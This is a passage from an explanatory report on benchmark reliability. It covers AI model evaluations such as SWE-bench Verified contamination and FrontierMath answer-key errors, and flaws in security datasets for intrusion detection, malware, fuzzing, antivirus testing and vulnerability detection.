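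Ranking models also requires testing them under the same conditions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the organization's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Comparing one model's score from the first set-up with another model's score from the second could easily put the two in the wrong order.

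A correct ranking on one kind of task also doesn't necessarily hold on another. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index that combines many benchmarks, but Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it trailed by 164 to 167 on the software benchmarks alone. Similarly, a ranking on MultiNLI can't show which model best handles the kinds of sentences in HANS, which MultiNLI hardly contains.

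Some decisions depend on what a model can do rather than how it ranks. A government that wants to know whether a model could break into a hospital's network won't learn much from hearing that it is the second-best model available.

### Saturation across 60 benchmarks

Score inflation is harmless to a ranking only while the benchmark can still separate the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied how often language model benchmarks become saturated. It distinguishes saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still far from the highest score that seems achievable. Better models may later overcome stagnation.

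Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / sqrt((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. The effective number of test items is *m*, which Akhtar and colleagues set to the square root of the actual number so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate the results. They count an index of 0.7 or above as high. The formula doesn't include how close the scores are to a ceiling, so it can also give a high value for a benchmark that has merely stagnated.

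By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often than newer ones. The exact share depends heavily on *m*. On a benchmark with 500 tasks and top scores of 80% and 75%, *m* is about 22 and the index is 0.85, which is high. If *m* is instead 500, the full number of tasks, the index is 0.03, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed little, so the link with age is more trustworthy than the share of benchmarks that were saturated.

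Expert-curated benchmarks took longer to saturate. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show much. A large effect would also be surprising, because private data stops models from memorizing the answers but not from getting better at the task, and either can saturate a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is valid, saturation can mean that the task is solved.

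### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix real bugs. Each task gives it a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. The agent must change the code so that it passes tests the agent cannot see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the benchmark as a more reliable version of an earlier one. Software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for unfair tests and vague descriptions, and kept 500.

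Eighteen months later, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To determine whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the bug report never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the report didn't describe.

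That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every sound task and failed every flawed one would score around 84%. The best systems scored 80.9%, so they were much closer to the real ceiling than they appeared.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, which involved Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled this name from a later version of the software. That could be general knowledge, since Django is popular, but other evidence suggests that models were trained on the benchmark itself. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks over as many as 15 turns. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a fragment of the bug report, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier,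 recited details of both the report and the fix.

The examples prove that each of these models had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training, but they do not show how many points it gained as a result. Unfair tests lower scores and memorization raises them, so 80.9% could be too low or too high. OpenAI judged that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting the score.

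OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, in which its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Within five months the company had audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Epoch AI, an outside research group, now also publishes reviews of benchmark quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and its *SWE-bench Verified* page labels that benchmark "flawed".

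### FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a researcher in the field hours or days. According to Scientific American, the best of the early language models that Epoch AI tested solved less than 2% of them. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts.

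Epoch AI announced in May 2026, on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems that June and removed 12, leaving 338. Even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about two-thirds on the uncorrected version. If Todd's figure for 2025 comes from that version, some of the later rise is due to better answer keys. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the 43 hardest problems, missing about one.

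Contamination is an unlikely explanation for a score this high, because Epoch AI has made only 12 of the problems public. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, which gives it an advantage over other developers. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which is much stronger evidence of skill because there was no answer key to leak.

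Models have nearly exhausted FrontierMath, and in controlled tests they have also solved difficult problems outside it, though with lower scores. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems and 24 hours without human help. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems, and a system that an academic team had built around it solved nine.

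A new test from Epoch AI makes it possible to compare models again by using only problems that nobody had solved when it was made. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures (3%), and the other four models solved none.

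## Intrusion detection, malware and fuzzing benchmarks that rewarded artefacts

In image recognition, every model scored lower on rebuilt test sets, but the ranking stayed almost the same. Older security benchmarks have a worse record, largely because of where their data came from. Real attacks are rare, and recordings of network traffic contain people's passwords and emails, so researchers have often simulated their data or combined it from mismatched sources. Either method can leave traces that distinguish attacks from harmless activity but have nothing to do with attacking.

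### A simulated Air Force base

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer or network and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared such systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. To protect privacy, the laboratory generated both the normal traffic and the attacks on a small test network that simulated an Air Force base. *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) describes the second round, in which eight research groups received three weeks of training traffic and then had to find about 200 attacks in two further weeks of traffic. The best four systems found 40–55% of the attacks they were designed to find, with no more than ten false alarms a day.

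*Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (McHugh, 2000) objected that Lincoln Laboratory had published no evidence that its simulated traffic would cause false alarms at the same rate as real traffic. The simulated network also seemed too quiet, carrying between 9 and 51 kilobits per second on four days that McHugh checked. It supposedly served hundreds of workstations, while a university building with about 100 averaged around 500 kilobits per second. Probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, were by far the most common hostile activity in practice but made up only about a fifth of the simulated attacks. McHugh asked whether any of this mattered and answered "Perhaps and perhaps not", because it was up to the evaluators to show that it didn't.

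*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed that artefacts in the data mattered, using a detector that "could not possibly work". The detector reads one byte from each packet that opens a connection into the network. It records the values of that byte that occur in training, then raises an alarm at any new value. Mahoney and Chan used the first two weeks of data to choose promising bytes, then trained and tested on the later weeks. The best version used the third byte of the sender's address and detected 79 of 177 attacks (45%), which would have put it among the top systems of 1999. They then repeated the test with real traffic from a university server mixed in.

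| Byte examined | Attacks found in simulated traffic | False alarms | Attacks found in mixed traffic | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time to live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |

The simulation was too regular. In the attack-free weeks, only 29 outside addresses opened connections, so an attacker's address was usually new. The university server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and new ones kept appearing. With that much variety, the third byte had presumably taken every possible value in the training data, which would explain why the detector raised no alarms.

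The time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one, revealed attacks for another reason. Malicious packets had a value of 126 or 253, while almost all harmless ones had 127 or 254 (KDnuggets, 2007). Mahoney and Chan believe this happened because Lincoln Laboratory generated the two kinds of traffic on different machines.

A trivial detector's success doesn't prove that the serious systems relied on the same clues. But Mahoney and Chan had noticed the problem in detectors of their own, which flagged attacks on public web servers simply because the sender was new. To fix this, they proposed mixing real traffic into the simulated data. When they ran five anomaly detectors on the mixed traffic, the detectors found fewer attacks, though for more plausible reasons. Other researchers could copy the method, but they would need their own real traffic, since the privacy concerns that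 led to the simulation also make real recordings hard to share.

### Duplicates in KDD Cup 99

The KDD Cup, a data mining competition, turned the 1998 recordings into a table that became the most widely used dataset in the field. Each of its 4.9 million training records describes one network connection with 41 features. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set* (2009), Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues point out that these features leave out the telltale header values, but they found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were duplicates.

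Most of the duplicates were attacks. An attack that floods a network creates a huge number of identical connections, and two such attacks made up over 71% of the test set. A detector could therefore score well by recognizing those two attacks, which Tavallaee and colleagues note are easy to spot by other means. The duplicates could also lower a detector's score. A support vector machine, one of the standard methods, scored only 65% because it misclassified a single record that appeared very often.

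Tavallaee and colleagues then trained seven ordinary learning methods three times each, on different samples. All 21 models correctly classified the same 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records, so most of the benchmark was too easy to distinguish one method from another. Many published papers had drawn their test data at random from the training set, so a 98% detection rate in one of them meant very little. Removing duplicate records does not help much, since all 21 models were still right on 94% of the distinct training records and 83% of the distinct test records.

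The replacement, NSL-KDD, keeps one copy of each record and samples more heavily from those that the 21 models got wrong, which lowers scores and spreads them out. Resampling can't make simulated traffic realistic, and Tavallaee and colleagues concede that some of McHugh's objections still apply. The new scores are also hard to interpret as detection rates, because the mix of records now depends on which ones seven particular methods misclassified.

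### Repairs to CICIDS2017

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity intended CICIDS2017 as a modern alternative. It contains five days of traffic from July 2017, again recorded on a test network with simulated attacks. The program CICFlowMeter grouped the packets into flows, each a conversation between two machines, and calculated about 80 features for every flow.

Users soon reported errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists duplicated packets, incorrectly built flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels, among others. Many of these errors came from CICFlowMeter, which also miscalculated features and misidentified protocols, according to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024). In the main re-examinations, as summarized in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), Engelen and colleagues documented the errors in flows and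 labels and released corrected data, and Lanvin and colleagues showed that such errors substantially change detection results. The older scores are therefore unreliable but not necessarily too high, because wrong labels cause some correct answers to be marked wrong, while a detector that has learned the tool's errors may score higher.

Published results are also hard to compare. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that papers reporting results on CICIDS2017 had used different versions of it, some of which left out whole classes of traffic. Corrected releases add more versions, which makes comparison harder, at least until researchers settle on one.

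Cleaning also reveals how little data there is on some attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* starts from the corrected release and removes duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. Of the 1.7 million flows that remain, 104 are web attacks and 11 exploit Heartbleed, a bug in encryption software. The study leaves out Heartbleed and tests on 32 web attacks, so few that a detector could miss them all with hardly any effect on its overall accuracy. The formula for systems fixed in advance gives a margin of error of 24 points for a detector's recall on 32 independent cases.

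### Malware classifiers that trained on the future

Malware researchers can collect real samples instead of simulating data, but they still have to decide how to split the samples into training and test sets. They usually split them at random. By 2018, published F1 scores for Android malware classifiers had reached 0.99, which made the problem look nearly solved.

Random splits poorly reflect how people use a classifier, because malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family has ten members and each has an 80% chance of landing in the training set, the chance that a test app has none of its nine relatives in training is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The classifier has therefore almost certainly seen a close relative of the app, possibly one released years after it. In real use, when a new family appears after training, the classifier has seen none of its members.

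*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) calls this temporal bias. Its evaluation software, also named TESSERACT, requires every training app to be older than every test app. The malicious and harmless apps must also come from the same period, since a classifier could otherwise separate 2013 malware from 2015 games by signs of age. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware, for the base-rate reasons explained earlier. The software can then score a classifier on successive periods to show how quickly its performance decays.

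Pendlebury and colleagues applied these rules to three published classifiers and 129,000 apps spanning more than three years, and concluded that both kinds of bias commonly inflate results. In the extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), even regularly retrained classifiers did not always perform consistently over time. A classifier with an F1 of 0.99 on a random split may still be very good at recognizing malware families it knows, which is useful but easier than catching new ones. Researchers have since run similar time-ordered tests on vulnerability detectors.

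### Planted bugs in fuzzing benchmarks

A fuzzer looks for bugs by running a program on generated inputs until it crashes. Most fuzzers start from sample files, change them at random, and keep any changed file that makes the program do something new, such as run code that no earlier input had reached. To compare fuzzers, researchers need programs with known bugs, and a tool called LAVA made it possible to plant thousands of them. The resulting test set, LAVA-M, has 2,265 planted bugs in four standard Unix utilities, all but 129 of them in one program.

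According to *Adaptive Grey-Box Fuzz-Testing with Thompson Sampling* (2018), every bug triggers only when four bytes at a certain position in the input match a fixed "magic" value. Even if the position is known, a fuzzer that has to match all four bytes at once would need about 50 days to try all 2³² (about 4.3 billion) values at 1,000 runs a second. A fuzzer that detects each correct byte separately needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts, which take about a second.

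Researchers built fuzzers that could get past difficult checks in a program. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes how Steelix and Angora modify the program under test so that it shows progress toward meeting a condition. Driller occasionally uses another tool to work out which input would pass a difficult check, and T-Fuzz removes checks from the program.

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes LAVA's bugs as "solved" by modern fuzzers, and cites findings that the bugs differ from real vulnerabilities and encourage overfitting. A fuzzer that is good at matching magic values can find nearly all the bugs in LAVA-M, but real bugs are much more varied. The skill is still useful, because real programs also check for magic values, often to identify a file's type.

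Many researchers instead counted crashes in ordinary software, which also proved unreliable. Klees and colleagues found problems in all 32 fuzzing papers they examined. In their own experiments, a common method for removing duplicates left 57,142 supposedly unique crashes in one program. When they applied the developers' later patches, nine bug fixes eliminated every crash.

Chance can also reverse a comparison between fuzzers. On another program, a single run of the popular fuzzer AFL produced about 1,200 crashing inputs, while a single run of AFLFast, a newer variant, produced about 800. Over 30 runs each, the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Klees and colleagues recommended repeated runs of at least 24 hours, statistical tests, different starting files and, above all, counting known bugs. They still considered LAVA a better measure than crash counts, and called for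 a good shared benchmark.

*Magma* (2020) responded by putting real bugs back into current versions of real programs. Added code records whether the fuzzer reached the faulty lines and whether it met the conditions that trigger the fault. The original release had 118 bugs in seven programs, including widely used software for images, documents and encryption.

A benchmark built on real software needs maintenance because the software changes. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Magma* that 57 of the 138 bugs in a later version of the benchmark no longer fitted the current code. Their 2025 update has 127 bugs. In 24-hour tests, AFL++ triggered 40 of them, Honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10, so the results still distinguish these fuzzers and leave them much room to improve.

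Google's FuzzBench, launched in 2020, made fuzzing experiments more consistent by running fuzzers under the same conditions on a common set of open-source programs, with repeated trials. It ranks fuzzers mainly by how much code they reach, but Klees and colleagues had warned that this measure may be only weakly related to the number of bugs found.

A benchmark built from real bugs may still not be a fair sample of the bugs in a program. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* gives the example of a program that reads JSON. If the known bugs are all in the parser, a fuzzer that produces random garbage will beat one that writes valid JSON and reaches the rest of the program. The ranking could be reversed if the undiscovered bugs are deeper in the program.

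### The antivirus tests of 2015

Researchers can benefit from artefacts without knowing about them. Antivirus companies, however, use test results to sell their products, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in the tests.

On April 30, 2015, three testing labs, AV-Comparatives, AV-Test and Virus Bulletin, revoked all the awards they had given the Chinese company Qihoo 360 that year. Their joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, said that every copy Qihoo submitted had a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on by default and Qihoo's own engine switched off. The public version used Qihoo's engine, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, and the labs said this version would provide considerably less protection.

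Qihoo denied manipulating the tests. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) quotes the company's reply that it had declared the configuration and the labs had confirmed it. Qihoo said the Bitdefender engine was off in the public version because most users had less powerful devices. It also called the labs' standards outdated and too focused on Western internet users, and it withdrew from the tests.

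Qihoo had also accused two competitors, Baidu and Tencent, of gaming the tests. The labs said in their April 30 statement that they had found no evidence that either had gained an advantage. Within a week, however, AV-Test reported that Tencent's software was skipping the programs AV-Test used to measure speed. AV-Test's chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*) that the software recognized these programs by file name and that its list of names grew each month to match the next test. When AV-Test renamed the files, Tencent's product became much slower.

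Tencent replied that, unlike Qihoo, it had submitted the same product its users got, and that a remarkable gain in speed justified a minimal loss of security. *Tencent to sue testing lab over cheating claims* (He, 2015) reports that the company planned legal action.

Qihoo's scores may have been accurate for the product the labs received, so the main question is how many users had that configuration. AV-TEST later dealt with this by scoring the versions separately. In October 2017, it gave Qihoo's software 1 point for protection with its default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. The Tencent case is closer to grader gaming. Renaming a file doesn't make it harder to scan, so the slowdown after the renaming is strong evidence that the earlier speed came from recognizing the test. Tencent's reply doesn't address this, since a product can be identical for everyone and still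 be fast only on the programs in the test.

### An audit of 30 papers

To find out how common such problems are, Arp and colleagues examined 30 machine learning papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls, and a third settled disputes. When the evidence was unclear, they gave the paper the benefit of the doubt.

Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The most common was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem, which affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, where the model benefits from information it wouldn't have in practice, affected 73%. It includes tuning on the test set and training on data newer than the test data. More than half of the papers used unsuitable performance measures, tested only in the laboratory, or failed to consider attackers who target the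 model itself. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 49 of 135 replied, and all of them agreed that their work might suffer from at least one pitfall.

A pitfall doesn't necessarily change the result, so Arp and colleagues also re-ran four published approaches. They noticed that Android malware collections often take harmless apps from Google's store and most malicious ones from Chinese stores. A classifier called Drebin did worse when both kinds came from Google's store. One of its five strongest signs of a harmless app had been the address play.google.com. In the other two experiments in the table, they kept the data and replaced a neural network with a much simpler method.

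| Task | What changed | Original result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware | Malware from the same store as the harmless apps | 96% of malware found | 85% |
| Vulnerability detection | Simple linear model in place of VulDeePecker | 82% of vulnerable snippets found | 96% |
| Intrusion detection | Rule based on packets per ten seconds in place of Kitsune | 88% of attack packets found | 99.6% |

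The simple methods had the same false-alarm rates as the neural networks they replaced. The intrusion data came from a small network of household devices, where normal activity seems to stop as soon as the attack begins, so counting packets was enough to detect it. Success on these data therefore can't justify a complicated detector. The one-byte detector had led to much the same conclusion in 2003. This doesn't prove that Kitsune, the original detector, would fail against subtler attacks.

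The fourth experiment is more encouraging. Programs that identify coders by their style had learned to recognize unused code that contestants in a programming competition copied from one entry to the next. Removing this code from the test files reduced accuracy by 48%. But when Arp and colleagues also removed it from the training files, accuracy was only 6–7% below the original. The programs could recognize style, but had relied on the copied code because it was an easier clue.

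Arp and colleagues chose these four examples from areas in which they had published, so the size of the drops can't be applied to the other papers. The audit is better evidence of how often researchers use risky evaluation methods than of how much those methods inflate scores.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) is a similar audit of security research that involves large language models. It found contamination (which it calls data leakage) in more than 20% of papers and judged it likely in more than another 20%. Over 20% also had problems such as truncating overly long inputs or not stating exactly which model they had used. The papers discussed only about 16% of the pitfalls, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Arp and colleagues' 22% because the two audits used different lists. Papers on detecting and repairing vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls on average, while fuzzing papers avoided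 them more consistently.

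## Audits of vulnerability datasets

The main datasets for vulnerability detectors contain flaws from real software, so they avoid the simulation artifacts in older security benchmarks. Their weak point is the labels. The datasets contain hundreds of thousands of functions, too many for people to review, so their creators inferred which ones were vulnerable from how developers had fixed past flaws. Several teams have since checked samples of the labels by hand.

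Errors in a few datasets can affect much of the field. Of the 81 papers surveyed by Risse and colleagues, 53 used at least one of BigVul, Devign and ReVeal. BigVul and Devign each appeared in 36 papers, and ReVeal in 22. The survey also found that 88% of the papers classify single functions as vulnerable or not. That share rose from 57% in 2021 to 95% in 2024. Only 10 papers worked with files, commits or whole programs.

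### From patch to label

Developers save their work as commits, each a set of changes with a short message. BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul all use commits that fix a vulnerability, and label the earlier version of every function changed in such a commit as vulnerable. The datasets differ in how they find these commits and where they get their safe examples.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2020) built BigVul, the dataset presented in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, from the public database of CVE entries. They kept the entries whose links led to a public code repository and followed the links to the commit. For Google Chrome, they took bug numbers from its release announcements and searched for them in a copy of its code on GitHub. They labeled the functions that a fix changed as vulnerable and the other functions in the same files as safe. This produced 11,823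 vulnerable and 253,096 safe functions from 348 projects.

*Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) searched the commit messages of four open-source projects for security-related words such as "injection". This left 48,687 commits, which four security researchers sorted by hand into those that fixed a vulnerability and those that didn't. The sorting, including a second round of labeling, took 600 hours, or about 44 seconds per commit. Every function that a commit changed was given the commit's label. The public version covers two of the projects, FFmpeg and QEMU.

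To build *DiverseVul*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) collected links to commits from two websites where developers discuss security issues. Because these discussions also mention commits that introduced a flaw, the team skipped links in comments that contained "introduced" or "first included", and read every commit that changed ten or more functions. The dataset has 18,945 vulnerable functions from 797 projects. Its 330,492 safe examples are the repaired versions of those functions and the unchanged functions in the same files.

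Each step introduces errors. A commit may be mistaken for a vulnerability fix because its message contains a suspicious word or because a bug number led to the wrong change. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) found in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* that most of the Chrome vulnerabilities in BigVul had been traced incorrectly. Chrome accounts for 36% of the functions labeled vulnerable in the version they examined.

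A commit that fixes a vulnerability often changes other functions too, and a dataset that labels every changed function as vulnerable can mislabel them. Suppose a function overflows a buffer because it isn't given the buffer's size. The developer adds a parameter for the size, and every function that calls this one must be edited to supply it. If ten functions call it, the dataset gains one correct label and ten wrong ones. Risse and colleagues call the edits to the calling functions structural changes. Developers also make unrelated edits in the same commit, such as removing spaces or adding comments, and the dataset labels those functions vulnerable as well.

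The safe labels are also unreliable, for a different reason: a function is labeled safe because one particular fix didn't change it, so it may still contain an undiscovered flaw. Croft and colleagues found identical code in BigVul labeled both safe and vulnerable, because someone had discovered its flaw after an earlier fix to the same file. Such contradictions affect only about 0.1% of BigVul, but flaws that nobody has reported don't produce them.

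### Checking the labels by hand

Risse and colleagues randomly sampled 100 functions labeled vulnerable from each of the three datasets. Two security researchers independently read each function's commit and, where one existed, its CVE report, then judged whether the function was the source of a vulnerability. They allowed themselves 15 minutes per function and spent more than 150 hours on the work. They agreed on 82% of the functions (Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) and resolved their disagreements by discussion.

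| Of 100 functions labeled vulnerable | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable | 39 | 47 | 65 |
| Commit fixed no vulnerability | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Structural change | 29 | 19 | 23 |
| Unrelated edit | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| No decision | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The errors reflect how each team found its commits. DiverseVul's creators relied on developers' own discussions of security issues, and the DiverseVul sample contained one function from a misidentified commit, compared with 27 in the Devign sample. Risse and colleagues attribute Devign's errors to its creators filtering commits only by keyword. That explanation overlooks the 600 hours of manual sorting that followed. However, the sorting averaged 44 seconds per commit, which is little time to understand a change to an unfamiliar program.

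Croft and colleagues had checked 70 functions labeled vulnerable in each of several datasets and found fewer errors. Chen and colleagues had checked 50 functions from DiverseVul and 50 from a pool of three older datasets that included BigVul.

| Share of "vulnerable" labels judged correct | BigVul | Devign | DiverseVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 54% | 80% | not checked |
| Risse and colleagues | 39% | 47% | 65% |
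| Chen and colleagues | 25% | not checked | 60% |

Chance could explain part of the disagreement over BigVul, especially since Chen and colleagues' percentages for it are consistent with a sample of only 32 functions, but it can't explain a 33-point gap on Devign. The more likely reason is that the teams used different standards. Croft and colleagues asked whether the changed lines were relevant to the reported vulnerability, and counted ambiguous cases as correct, such as a function that calls the vulnerable one. If a developer could have fixed the flaw in either the calling or the called function, Risse and colleagues counted only the called function as vulnerable. Chen and colleagues were stricter still, and also rejected functions that contained only part of a flaw spread over several functions.

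Risse and colleagues also suggest that the difference arose because Croft and colleagues checked functions with both labels, and safe labels are right more often than vulnerable ones. But Croft and colleagues state that they examined only functions labeled vulnerable, so this can't explain the difference.

Wrong labels limit how well an accurate detector can score. Suppose a perfect detector flags every truly vulnerable function and no others, and all the safe labels are right. On BigVul, it would flag only the 39% of functions labeled vulnerable that really are, giving it 100% precision, 39% recall and an F1 of 0.56. Under Croft and colleagues' more lenient estimate of BigVul's label accuracy, its F1 would be 0.70. Risse and colleagues report a best published F1 of 0.96 on BigVul. A detector with that score must be reproducing many of the wrong labels, and even a classifier that uses only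 word counts reaches 0.86. On DiverseVul, a perfect detector would score 0.79 but the best published result is 0.48, so wrong labels alone don't guarantee high scores.

To measure the effect of labeling errors, Croft and colleagues tested a detector called LineVul on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these were originally labeled "vulnerable", so every alarm counted as correct under the original labels. Under the corrected labels, precision fell to 71% on Devign and 50% on BigVul. Both figures are below the share of truly vulnerable functions in the samples (80% and 54%), so LineVul flagged at least as large a share of the mislabeled functions as of the vulnerable ones.

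### Duplicates

If the same function appears in both the training and the test data, a detector can classify it from memory. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) looked for duplicates in seven datasets that store each function as a pair of versions, from before and after the fix. After stripping out all whitespace, they first removed repeated pairs, then pairs whose two versions were identical, and finally pairs whose vulnerable version matched the fixed version in another pair. Each percentage in the table is a share of the pairs left after the previous step.

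| Dataset | Pairs at the start | Repeated pairs | Identical versions | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,635 | 0.1% | 94.4% | 3.3% |
| CVEfixes | 41,829 | 54.0% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| DiverseVul | 14,484 | 0.1% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| PrimeVul | 4,704 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 304,726 | 7.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

The 94.4% for BigVul must come almost entirely from the dataset's ordinary safe examples, rather than from supposed fixes that changed nothing. BigVul includes functions that the fix never touched, and the two versions of such a function are identical. The copy of BigVul that Croft and colleagues used had 188,636 functions, one more than Li and colleagues started with, and 5.78% of them were labelled "vulnerable". That leaves about 177,730 untouched functions, close to the 177,842 identical pairs that Li and colleagues removed.

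The remaining hundred or so may be functions in which the fix changed only whitespace. The same explanation fits DiverseVul, where Chen and colleagues traced 4% of the labels they checked to whitespace-only changes, close to the 3.5% share of identical pairs.

Li and colleagues removed 67% of all pairs during cleaning. Without BigVul's identical pairs, the figure would be about 21%, and most of the remaining removals came from CVEfixes.

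Functions can also be nearly identical, for example when a dataset includes several versions of the same program. Croft and colleagues found that 17% of functions in BigVul and 10% in Devign had a near-copy with the same label. When they removed test functions that had a near-copy in the training data, LineVul's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, fell from 0.28 to 0.24 on Devign. It barely changed on BigVul (from 0.830 to 0.829), so near-copies explain little of the high scores on that dataset.

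Near-copies matter much more in D2A, which takes its labels from a program that checks code for errors. About 98% of its functions had near-copies, and the score of the detection model LineVul fell from 0.77 to 0.14 without them. Juliet, a set of artificial test programs, had no wrong labels in the sample, but 84% of its functions had near-copies.

Datasets also overlap. Li and colleagues found that DiverseVul contains 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerabilities, and BigVul contains 19% of DiverseVul's. Anyone who trains a detector on one of these datasets and tests it on another has to remove the shared functions first.

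### Flaws that depend on other code

Even a correct label may be impossible to determine from the function alone. Risse and colleagues' reviewers concluded that all 151 functions they had found to be truly vulnerable required context from outside the function to judge. The reviewers had agreed on 98% of these judgments before discussing them.

Whether a function is vulnerable can depend on the code that calls it. For example, DiverseVul includes a TensorFlow Lite function with a division by zero (CVE-2021-29599), which is a vulnerability only if some caller can pass the function a zero.

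Across the datasets, 40–47% of the flaws depended on the vulnerable function's arguments, and another 43–52% depended on functions it called. For example, whether a buffer can overflow in one BigVul function (CVE-2019-14816) depends on what a helper function returns. The remaining flaws depended on global settings, type definitions or the user's system.

The reviewers also took 30 functions labeled safe from each dataset and tried to invent surrounding code that would make them vulnerable. They succeeded with 82 of the 90. For a function called HTTP_Clone, they wrote a small program that makes it follow a null pointer, an address that points to nothing. This is weaker evidence than the result for vulnerable functions, because many C functions will crash if passed a bad pointer, and the real program may never pass one. But it shows that a reader can seldom certify a function as safe without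 seeing the code around it.

A function can still contain evidence of whether it is vulnerable. An unchecked division is more likely to be a flaw than a checked one, and a detector could legitimately learn such odds. This audit therefore doesn't support the claim by Risse and colleagues that spurious correlations are the only plausible explanation for the detectors' good performance. They acknowledge that they haven't proved that the leading detectors rely on such correlations.

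### Self-contained functions in BenchVul

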